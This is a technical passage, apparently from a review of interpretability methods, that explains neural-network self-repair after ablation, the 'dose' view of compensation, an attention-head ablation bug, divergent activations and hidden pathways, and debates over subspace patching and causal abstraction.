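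Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2, but it can't explain compensation in general.

To find out why a layer's direct effect was usually larger than its ablation effect, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

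The MLP layers responded differently. Late MLPs tend to lower the logit of the model's leading answer, and after an ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs lowering the logit less.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tiny networks. In both, a component normally has the value u, and the output is y = x + f, where x is the component's value and f is the response of everything after it.

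erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged in both networks. In the first, y is always 0, so the component never influenced the output. In the second, y is always u, and the component supplied the entire output until the experimenter intervened. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a small ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant. The first network also shows that direct effects can mislead, as they did for L0H2, the head whose output later heads erased.

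### How much the network repairs

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the comparison into a measurement for single heads:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Then Δlogit is −0.2 and ΔDE is −0.5, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The rest of the network has made up for 60 per cent of the lost direct effect.

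Earlier studies had used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, usually a million tokens of it, and tested models from several families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it more than made up for removing the head, so the model did better without it. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

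One of them involves no reaction by any component. Before the model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the right token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The self-repair formula gives 0.19, even though no later head or MLP has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers, but treat the figure as rough. Zero-ablating one head of a small model reduced the scale on every token they examined, and resample ablation did so on 91 per cent. Some apparent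 self-repair is therefore a side effect of how the experimenter removed the head.

In the other mechanism, which McGrath and colleagues saw in MLPs, a later component opposes an earlier one less once the earlier one is removed. If one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this to a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for a tenth or more of a head's direct effect. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16 per cent of the tokens tested.

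### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation: later components always respond to a component's signal in proportion to its strength, and an ablation only changes that strength. Comparing the intact model with an ablated one can't test this, because two measurements fit a proportional response and a response that starts only when the signal disappears equally well. They therefore varied the signal in steps.

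They asked four language models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Rome". They kept the pairs that each model judged correctly (478 to 598 per model) and measured the *margin*, the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model they found one or two *core* MLP neurons that strongly affected the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement lowered the margin by 53 to 57 per cent.

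Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Then

m = (a + a′) / 2

Δ = a′ − a

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ

The number λ is the *dose*. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activation, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's. At λ = 0 it sits halfway between them and no longer distinguishes true from false. Any value v that an ordinary ablation puts in the neuron also corresponds to a dose:

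λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 4. On the true statement, Δ is −4, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2. The experimenter meant to remove the signal but has pushed it past its value for a false statement. On the false statement, Δ is 4 and the dose is +2, so zeroing the neuron doubles its usual signal.

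Mean ablation comes closer to removing the signal, since the average over a balanced set of statements lies near m. But if a neuron's activations on two partners are almost equal, Δ is tiny and even a small distance from m is a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found mean ablations with doses as large as 5.1. A value resampled from another statement gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether that statement was true or false. This may account for some of the noise in earlier studies.

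Ahmad and colleagues then studied how later parts of the network responded. For each direction r, which could be a neuron or a direction in a layer's output, they set the dose on the core, replaced r's activation with its value on the partner statement at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is r's contribution, E_r. It is positive if r supports the right verdict and negative if r opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions came close to straight lines:

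E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

The constant own_r is r's contribution when the core gives no signal, and γ_r measures how that contribution depends on the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call r a *counterweight* if γ_r is negative and a *relay* if it is positive. One counterweight in the Mistral model has own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398.

| Dose on the core | State of the core's signal | The neuron's contribution to the margin |
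|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | −0.79 |
| 0 | Removed | −0.39 |
| −1 | Reversed | about 0 |

This neuron's contribution counts against the correct verdict both before and after the signal is removed, but only half as strongly afterwards. The contribution therefore rises by 0.40, and an experimenter who measured only that change would wrongly conclude that the neuron had begun to compensate for the missing signal.

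Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 directions downstream of a core. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed statistical significance. They counted a direction as following the law if its slope differed significantly from zero. This is a generous criterion because it doesn't require the points to lie on a line, and for a few of the 68 they barely do.

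Doses left out of the fitting give better evidence for the shape. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at λ = ½ and −½. The lines were typically off by about 9 per cent of a direction's range, and they explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The directions had already moved at λ = ½, where a backup that responds only when the signal fails would have stayed flat. But joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new points more accurately than the fitted lines did, so the true response is slightly curved. Beyond λ = −1 most directions level off, and the researchers don't apply the law there.

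They also tested whether the weights predict which directions will respond most. For each direction, they compared the vector that the core writes to the residual stream with the weights through which the direction reads from it, and scored the match relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this score and the size of γ_r was 0.55 in Llama and between 0.73 and 0.82 in the other three models. This suggests that γ_r reflects connections learned in training and isn't just a product of the intervention. However, the score can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay, and it predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

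### Opposition that was already there

In the first section's example of self-repair, a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6 because a later head's contribution rises by 1.4. Two different networks could produce these numbers. In one, the later head subtracts 1.4 as long as the first head's signal is at full strength. In the other, the later head is a backup that does nothing until the signal is completely gone, and then adds 1.4.

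| Strength of the first head's signal | First head | Counterweight | Sum | First head | Backup | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Half | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The sum falls by 0.6 from the top row to the bottom row in both networks. With the backup, the first head supplied 2.0, so the ablation understates its role. With the counterweight, the first head's signal added only 0.6 once the network had responded to it, so the ablation effect is accurate and the direct effect is misleading. If most self-repair works like the counterweight, a small ablation effect is better evidence than it seemed that the component adds little *on balance*, but it is still no evidence that the component is idle.

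It is less certain how much self-repair is of this kind. Ahmad and colleagues tested their law on Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small, taking two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core. Of the ten other heads in the circuit that lie in later layers, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13. Five of the seven were backup name movers, and two more backups had slopes that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The tenth head, L11H10, had a curved response, which became a straight line when Ahmad and colleagues added L10H7 to the core. L11H10 had been responding to the name movers largely through L10H7.

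"Opposition" is a misleading word for the backup heads, because a negative slope means only that a head contributes less when the core's signal is strong, and the head may still be helping. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the eight documented backups together added 0.57 to the right name's lead in the intact model and 1.68 once the name movers were gone. These heads were therefore already contributing in the intact model, although the paper calls such backups dormant. Their contribution also grew step by step as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers, which fits a graded response better than an on/off switch.

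Another result from 2026 fits less well. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the same naming task in models of different sizes, and split the loss after an ablation into parts:

H = D − R − B − N

H is how much the right name's lead falls, and D is the direct contribution of the removed heads. R is the drop in opposition from copy-suppression heads, B is the net change in all other components, and N is the effect of normalisation. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the network made up for 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from R and 0.51 from B.

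Gupta and colleagues then kept the ablated heads running but hid their output from selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads reduced their opposition, as expected from the dose law. The backup heads hardly responded, although they had responded to the full ablation, so they must react to something other than the missing signal itself, perhaps to changes in components in between. Ahmad and colleagues' slopes include such indirect routes, so the two results are compatible. However, a backup head of this kind is not a simple counterweight that reads the core directly.

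Normalisation also gives reason to doubt that there is only one explanation. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it produced at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the neurons they checked. But they swapped activations instead of deleting them, and a swap needn't shorten the residual stream. They acknowledge that their check does not carry over to deletion, where Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation had a sizeable effect.

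The evidence for the law also comes only from one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and ten heads in one well-studied circuit. Ahmad and colleagues chose 81 directions whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie", rather than sampling at random. The proportion of counterweights could be quite different elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out a component that has no role in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

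### Telling an idle component from a compensated one

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and null effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant unit, so those measurements can't tell the two apart, however precise they are. The proof doesn't cover the weights, which might still show that the backup is connected to the component it replaces. Without that evidence, the researcher has to disturb the network in more than one way to identify the backup.

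| Test | Idle component | Compensated component |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate it alone | No change | Little change |
| Ablate it and hold later components at their normal outputs | No change | Clear loss |
| Ablate it together with its backups | Same loss as ablating the backups | More than the separate losses added together |
| Vary its signal in steps | Later components stay the same | Later components respond |
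| Ablate it on unfamiliar inputs | No change | Possible loss, if the compensation fails |

*Joint ablation* is the most direct test, but testing every combination of heads is out of the question. Gong and colleagues make it affordable by starting from a set of heads that the researcher already suspects, S. For every other head u, they measure

growth(u) = effect of ablating u when S is gone − effect of ablating u when S is present

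A backup head scores high, while an idle head or one that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. The method needs only two measurements per candidate, no matter how many heads S contains.

When S was the three name movers, removing it reduced the right name's lead in GPT-2 small only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight known backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all these heads' separate effects. When Gong and colleagues ranked the remaining 141 heads by growth, a known backup outranked another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. To test whether any comparable damage would expose the same heads, they repeated the ranking with 16 other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the size of their effect on the output. The known backups then ranked slightly worse than chance.

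The method works less well where nobody has already mapped the circuit. Gong and colleagues compared growth with a separate measure of how much repair each head performs, in twelve tests covering four kinds of head. The two measures agreed in direction in eleven tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12.

A joint ablation that shows no effect isn't conclusive either, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong combination. Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26-head circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then measuring the gap between the two scores. They found no large gap when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets by adding one head at a time to make the gap as wide as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's normal score.

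A researcher can test for compensation without deleting the backups by *freezing* them. She ablates the component and holds the suspected backups at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that they cannot respond. Gupta and colleagues did this in Pythia models, after removing heads that contributed about the same amount in each model.

| Model size (parameters) | Direct contribution removed | Loss with nothing frozen | Loss with backup heads frozen | Loss with backup and copy-suppression heads frozen |
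|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Ordinary ablation of these heads in the smallest model would suggest that they do nothing or are slightly harmful. Freezing the heads that respond to the ablation reveals a loss of 0.73, nearly all of what the ablated heads had contributed. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss with freezing is twice the contribution removed, because the frozen heads also feed later components. Freezing is therefore better for detecting compensation than for measuring it.

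The table also gives a reason not to assume that a null result in a small model will hold in a large one. In the largest model, most of the loss remained even with nothing frozen. This is partly because its copy-suppression heads normally subtract only 0.2 logits from the right name's lead, compared with about 1.1 in the smallest model, so there is less suppression for an ablation to reduce.

*Graded doses* can reveal compensation when the researcher doesn't know which components might be compensating. She changes the component's signal in steps, from its normal value to its value on a contrasting input, and records the output and the contributions of later components at each step. If the component is idle, none of these change. If the output stays the same while several later contributions move in opposite directions, the component has an effect that the network is cancelling. The intermediate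 steps also distinguish a counterweight from a switch, as in the example with the half-strength signal. The method needs pairs of inputs that differ in one known respect, and it can show only the part of the component's role that depends on that difference.

It also helps to test a component on *unfamiliar inputs*. Wang and colleagues note that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts may well look redundant on a narrow slice of the data. For example, some backup heads look like spares on the templates about gifts and drinks, but Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, these heads move names while the name movers are intact.

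Compensation may also fail on new inputs, as Li and colleagues suspected of their bracket models. Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights stop tracking the core's signal once it moves outside its usual range, so an input that drives the signal that far could disrupt a balance that holds on all other inputs. Testing sentences about gifts is enough to support the claim that a head is unnecessary for naming the recipient of a gift, but a researcher who claims that the head does nothing at all has to look for inputs on which the rest of the network can't compensate for its removal.

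## When an intervention changes a lot: did it test the component's normal role?

Ablating a component can ruin a behaviour even if the component doesn't normally produce it. Cutting a computer's power cable stops its spellchecker, but the cable doesn't check spelling. Researchers usually want to conclude that the component normally produces the behaviour, and not just that it can influence it. To conclude that, a researcher needs to show that she changed what she meant to change, and that the network then responded through the computation it uses on ordinary inputs.

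### Zeroing the wrong numbers

A programming mistake can keep an intervention from testing a component's normal role. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Juli Huang, 2026) describes one such mistake in an existing program for ablating attention heads and measures its effects in GPT-2 small.

The first section's formula gives each head its own output matrix W_O. GPT-2's code instead places the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side in one vector of 768 numbers, 64 per head, and multiplies it by a single matrix that contains every head's W_O. The result, also 768 numbers long, goes into the residual stream. To ablate one head, the code has to zero that head's 64 numbers before the multiplication. The program that Huang audited zeroed 64 numbers after the multiplication, when each number was already a mixture of all 12 heads.

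Suppose a layer has two heads that each output one number, a = 3 and b = 1, and the matrix turns them into a + b and a − b.

| Intervention | Added to the residual stream | With a = 3, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (a + b, a − b) | (4, 2) |
| Zero the first head before the multiplication | (b, −b) | (1, −1) |
| Zero the first number after the multiplication | (0, a − b) | (0, 2) |

In the last row the first head still contributes to the second number, and part of the second head's contribution has gone.

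Huang compared the two methods by giving GPT-2 four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so that the model should supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the wrong method had a correlation of only 0.057 with those measured by the right one, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap. Nobody knows how many published results contain this mistake, which is easy to make because the faulty program runs normally and produces a normal-looking ranking. The corrected program includes an automatic test that easily catches the mistake by checking that only the chosen head's numbers change before the multiplication.

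### Floors, ceilings and matched controls

Even after a correct ablation, accuracy can hide partial damage, as Heimersheim and Nanda warned. GPT-2 completed 99.5 per cent of the copying sequences correctly, so small losses of confidence wouldn't show in its accuracy. Huang also tested GPT-2 on sums of two numbers up to 20. It got none of them right, so its accuracy couldn't fall.

The average log-probability of the right word in the copying task was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 per cent. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which would reduce the probability to about 29 per cent. A word with that probability can still be the model's first choice, so Huang measured damage by log-probability rather than accuracy. Accuracy might also have made the heads look specialised, because any loss on copying would have been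 compared with a loss of exactly zero on the sums.

Huang chose the five heads using half of the sequences and measured their effects using the other half. The study compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers. These had average effects of 0.03 and 0.05, and none of the 2,000 sets reached 0.41. The five heads therefore have a real effect on copying, and it is much larger than that of typical heads.

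It is less clear that the effect is specific to copying. Ablating these heads increased the loss on the sums, which GPT-2 can't do, by about two-thirds as much as the loss on copying, a difference of 0.139. Random sets of heads matched or beat that difference often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. Huang then reran the test once with 500 examples per task instead of 200, having decided in advance to report the result either way. The difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass this test, with a p-value of 0.001.

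Four of the five GPT-2 heads are in the first two layers, where damage could plausibly disrupt almost any task. Huang concludes that the heads' effect exceeds that of the controls, but does not claim that their function is to copy. Without the second task, a researcher could easily have called them copying heads.

### States the network never enters

Huang uses only zero ablation and acknowledges that setting a head's output to zero creates an activation that never occurs in training. Other replacement values reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose a component has the value 4 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 6 when it is plural.

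| Ablation | Replacement value | Relation to normal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Far from any value the component takes |
| Mean | 5 | Between the normal values, but never occurs |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | Normal for the component, but may contradict the rest of the network |

In the last row, the component may indicate a singular subject while other components indicate a plural one, which is an abnormal combination of individually normal values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two of them. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it lies 1.41 from the centre. If one patches enough pairs, the same thing happens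 with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods in language models: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and patching learned directions. All three produced activations that were detectably different from natural ones. The methods still often changed the output as intended, but this doesn't prove that they worked through the normal computation.

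Much of the divergence is harmless. If W is the next weight matrix and the deviation v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the rest of the network receives exactly what it would have received without the deviation. The danger is that an unnatural activation switches on a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive:

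unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an activation to class A if the three units sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. To move an activation from class B to class A, the experimenter adds the average class A activation minus the average class B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

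| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times, but for the first B it succeeds only through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. An experimenter who looked only at the output would think she had found how the network recognises class A. Averages can also mislead. The mean of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units are zero, so the network would assign it to class B.

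A divergent activation can also pass every test in one context and cause abnormal behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context signal to the example, and show that the shifted activation makes the network choose the third class when the signal would normally be too weak. When an intervention is trained, they partly remedy this by adding a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same intended meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. They stress that smaller deviations lower the risk of hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

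Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether bad interventions can be discarded by measuring how far they push an activation from natural ones. They built hidden pathways into four language models with up to seven billion parameters. They set each pathway's trigger just above the highest level that any test prompt reached, so the models answered as before. They then ran over a million interventions, most of them meant to change a verb between singular and plural or a pronoun between "he" and "she". They reran each one with the pathway switched off to see which successes had depended on it.

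Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether a successful intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism. Two standard distance measures detected these cases with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and no higher than 0.62 on the verb task; guessing would give 0.5. The pronoun scores are below 0.5 because interventions that used the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that used the normal one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger change.

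They had more success looking at later layers. They reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When they spread the pathway over 128 neurons that each stayed in range, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also checks for unusual combinations of neurons recovered some of that drop, but not in every model, so a pathway spread out this way can still go unnoticed.

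### Patching a direction that is normally dormant

Patching a single direction seems more precise than replacing a whole component, but it creates a problem of its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can pass a patching test even though neither of its two parts carries the signal. Their example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

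h = x · (1, 0, 1)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Unit h₁ copies the input but has no effect on the output. They call such a unit *causally disconnected*. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it *dormant*. Only h₃ carries the signal. Now take the direction halfway between the two units that don't carry it, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

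h′ = h + [v · (h_source − h)] v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

y = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The output changes from 1 to 5, exactly as if the experimenter had patched h₃. Patching h₁ alone does nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching h₂ alone does nothing because it is zero in both runs. But when the experimenter patches along a single direction that combines h₁ and h₂, the difference in h₁ between the runs moves h₂ away from zero, and h₂ then changes the output.

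Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of naming who received an object. The model must track whether the recipient's name came first or second. They used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns which directions to patch, to find one direction for this order in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It is a likely place for disconnected directions because its output matrix reduces 3,072 dimensions to 768 and so ignores at least three-quarters of them.

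The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means having no direct effect on where the three name-mover heads attend.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
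| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of it. A direction with a stronger effect could be found even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, so its effect can't have depended on anything the MLP had learned.

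They report a similar pattern for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching one MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole MLP activation. This may explain why other researchers were able to edit facts in layers where the model didn't seem to store them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction may also have a disconnected part. In the three-unit example, they apply the removal test to h₃, the unit that carries the signal. The test leaves only (0, 0.4, 0.2) of its direction, and patching along that changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead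 of 5, which means the test has removed 80 per cent of the correct direction's effect.

This objection depends on a detail. Makelov and colleagues rescale what is left to length one before patching, which gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but patching along this vector gives

h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (0, 1.6, 0.8) = (1, 1.6, 1.8), so y = 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5

The correct and misleading directions both keep their full effect, because every direction that affects the output in this network becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5 or its negative once its disconnected part is removed. The removal test therefore can't distinguish them here. Makelov and colleagues call the labels artificial in such a small network, since rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. The removal test is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP passes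 on 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They think a patch that switches only 4.2 per cent of the answers has found nothing, and they report scores of around 85 per cent for DAS in earlier work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so three with this much influence could together switch the answer. In the experiment on facts, Wu and colleagues object that each direction came from a single pair of examples. They say there was therefore no reason to expect it to work for other pairs, and that the experiment tested only the algorithm of returning the source prompt's answer.

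The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores the information. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and switched the answer as intended in about 70 per cent of cases in the residual stream after layer 8, but in only about 4 per cent in the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. On its own, the finding that patching one MLP direction removed 46.7 per cent of the preference would have suggested otherwise. The simplest warning sign in these results is that patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the entire MLP had a small opposite effect. Two real signals inside the MLP could cancel each other and produce the same numbers, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that this happens in as many layers as their results would require.

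Liu and Chen have the most evidence on how often real interventions go wrong in this way. When they trained DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but reached 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS searches for whatever changes the output, so it will use such a pathway if one is available. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent.

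In unmodified models, though, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using the main direction of variation in Pythia-6.9B and the direction it had previously found. DAS still succeeded on roughly a quarter to a third of examples, and none of those 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range neurons. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that the genuine signal is spread over many directions. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 per cent of the successes on verbs under the same restriction did rely on such neurons. The check would have missed nearly all pathways whose neurons stay in range, so the low figures are reassuring only about pathways that push neurons out of range.

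### Changing too little, or too much besides

Researchers often intervene on a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular, by using a probe to edit it, as in amnesic probing. A large effect then supports a claim about the property only if the edit changed that property and no others.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, check this with *validation probes*, which they train on separate data. Their task is to fill the gap in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door" with "locks" or "lock". The number of the subject, "boy", determines the answer, and the number of "keys" should be irrelevant. After an edit meant to make the subject plural, one validation probe reads the number of the subject and another reads the number of the nearer noun. With δ for the distance between two probability distributions, from 0 to 1,

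completeness = 1 − δ(subject's number after the edit, intended number)

selectivity = 1 − δ(other noun's number after the edit, its number before) / m

reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Here m is the largest possible distance, so selectivity also runs from 0 to 1. (Hewitt and Liang used "selectivity" to mean how much better a probe performs on real labels than on random ones.) When an edit is meant to delete a property instead of switching it, the goal is for the validation probe to give every value the same probability.

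Suppose that after the edit, the first probe gives a probability of 0.8 that the subject is plural, so completeness is 0.8. The second probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The distance is 0.3 and m is 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67 and reliability is 0.73. An edit that changes nothing would have perfect selectivity, but its completeness would be zero, and therefore so would its reliability.

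Canby and colleagues compared six methods for editing properties represented in BERT. All of them traded completeness (how fully the edit changes the target property) against selectivity (how little it changes other properties), and none was reliable in every layer. Linear methods did better in late layers, and nonlinear methods did better in early and middle layers. Methods that delete a property were far less reliable than methods that switch it to another value. More reliable edits also changed BERT's answers more, so an intervention may have little effect because the edit was weak.

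Deletion did poorly in these tests, and the amnesic probing experiments used one of the deletion methods tested here. Some of the harm in those experiments may therefore have come from damage to other properties. Elazar and colleagues' control for this relied on the model's answers, whereas validation probes would let a researcher check for such damage before looking at the answers.

The check also relies on reading activations, which is a problem for anyone who wants interventions to overrule probes. A validation probe can miss information that the model uses, or detect a change in information that the model ignores. In practice, a claim based on editing a property relies on a probe twice, once to make the edit and once to confirm it. The evidence on reliability also comes from one model and two properties with two values each, so the ranking of methods may differ for other models or properties.

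### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

When DAS finds swaps that change the output as a proposed algorithm requires, researchers often say that the network implements the algorithm. Philosophers and computer scientists call this relation *causal abstraction*. In general form, swapping one of the algorithm's variables means computing

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with some entries replaced by those of φ(h_source))

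where φ is an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rearranges the activation so that the variable occupies entries of its own. In DAS, φ is a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that, and some networks may store information in more complicated ways.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, every network implements every algorithm for its task if φ can be any invertible function.

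| Assumption | Why it seems reasonable |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | True of text and of digital images |
| In every layer, different inputs give different activations | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding |
| In every layer, some activation produces each possible output | Can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every word |
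| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order | Modern networks are very large |
| The network gives the right answers | Researchers rarely study how a network does a task that it fails |

Since no two inputs share an activation, φ can act as a lookup table. It can identify the two inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. Most of the algorithm is then in φ rather than the network.

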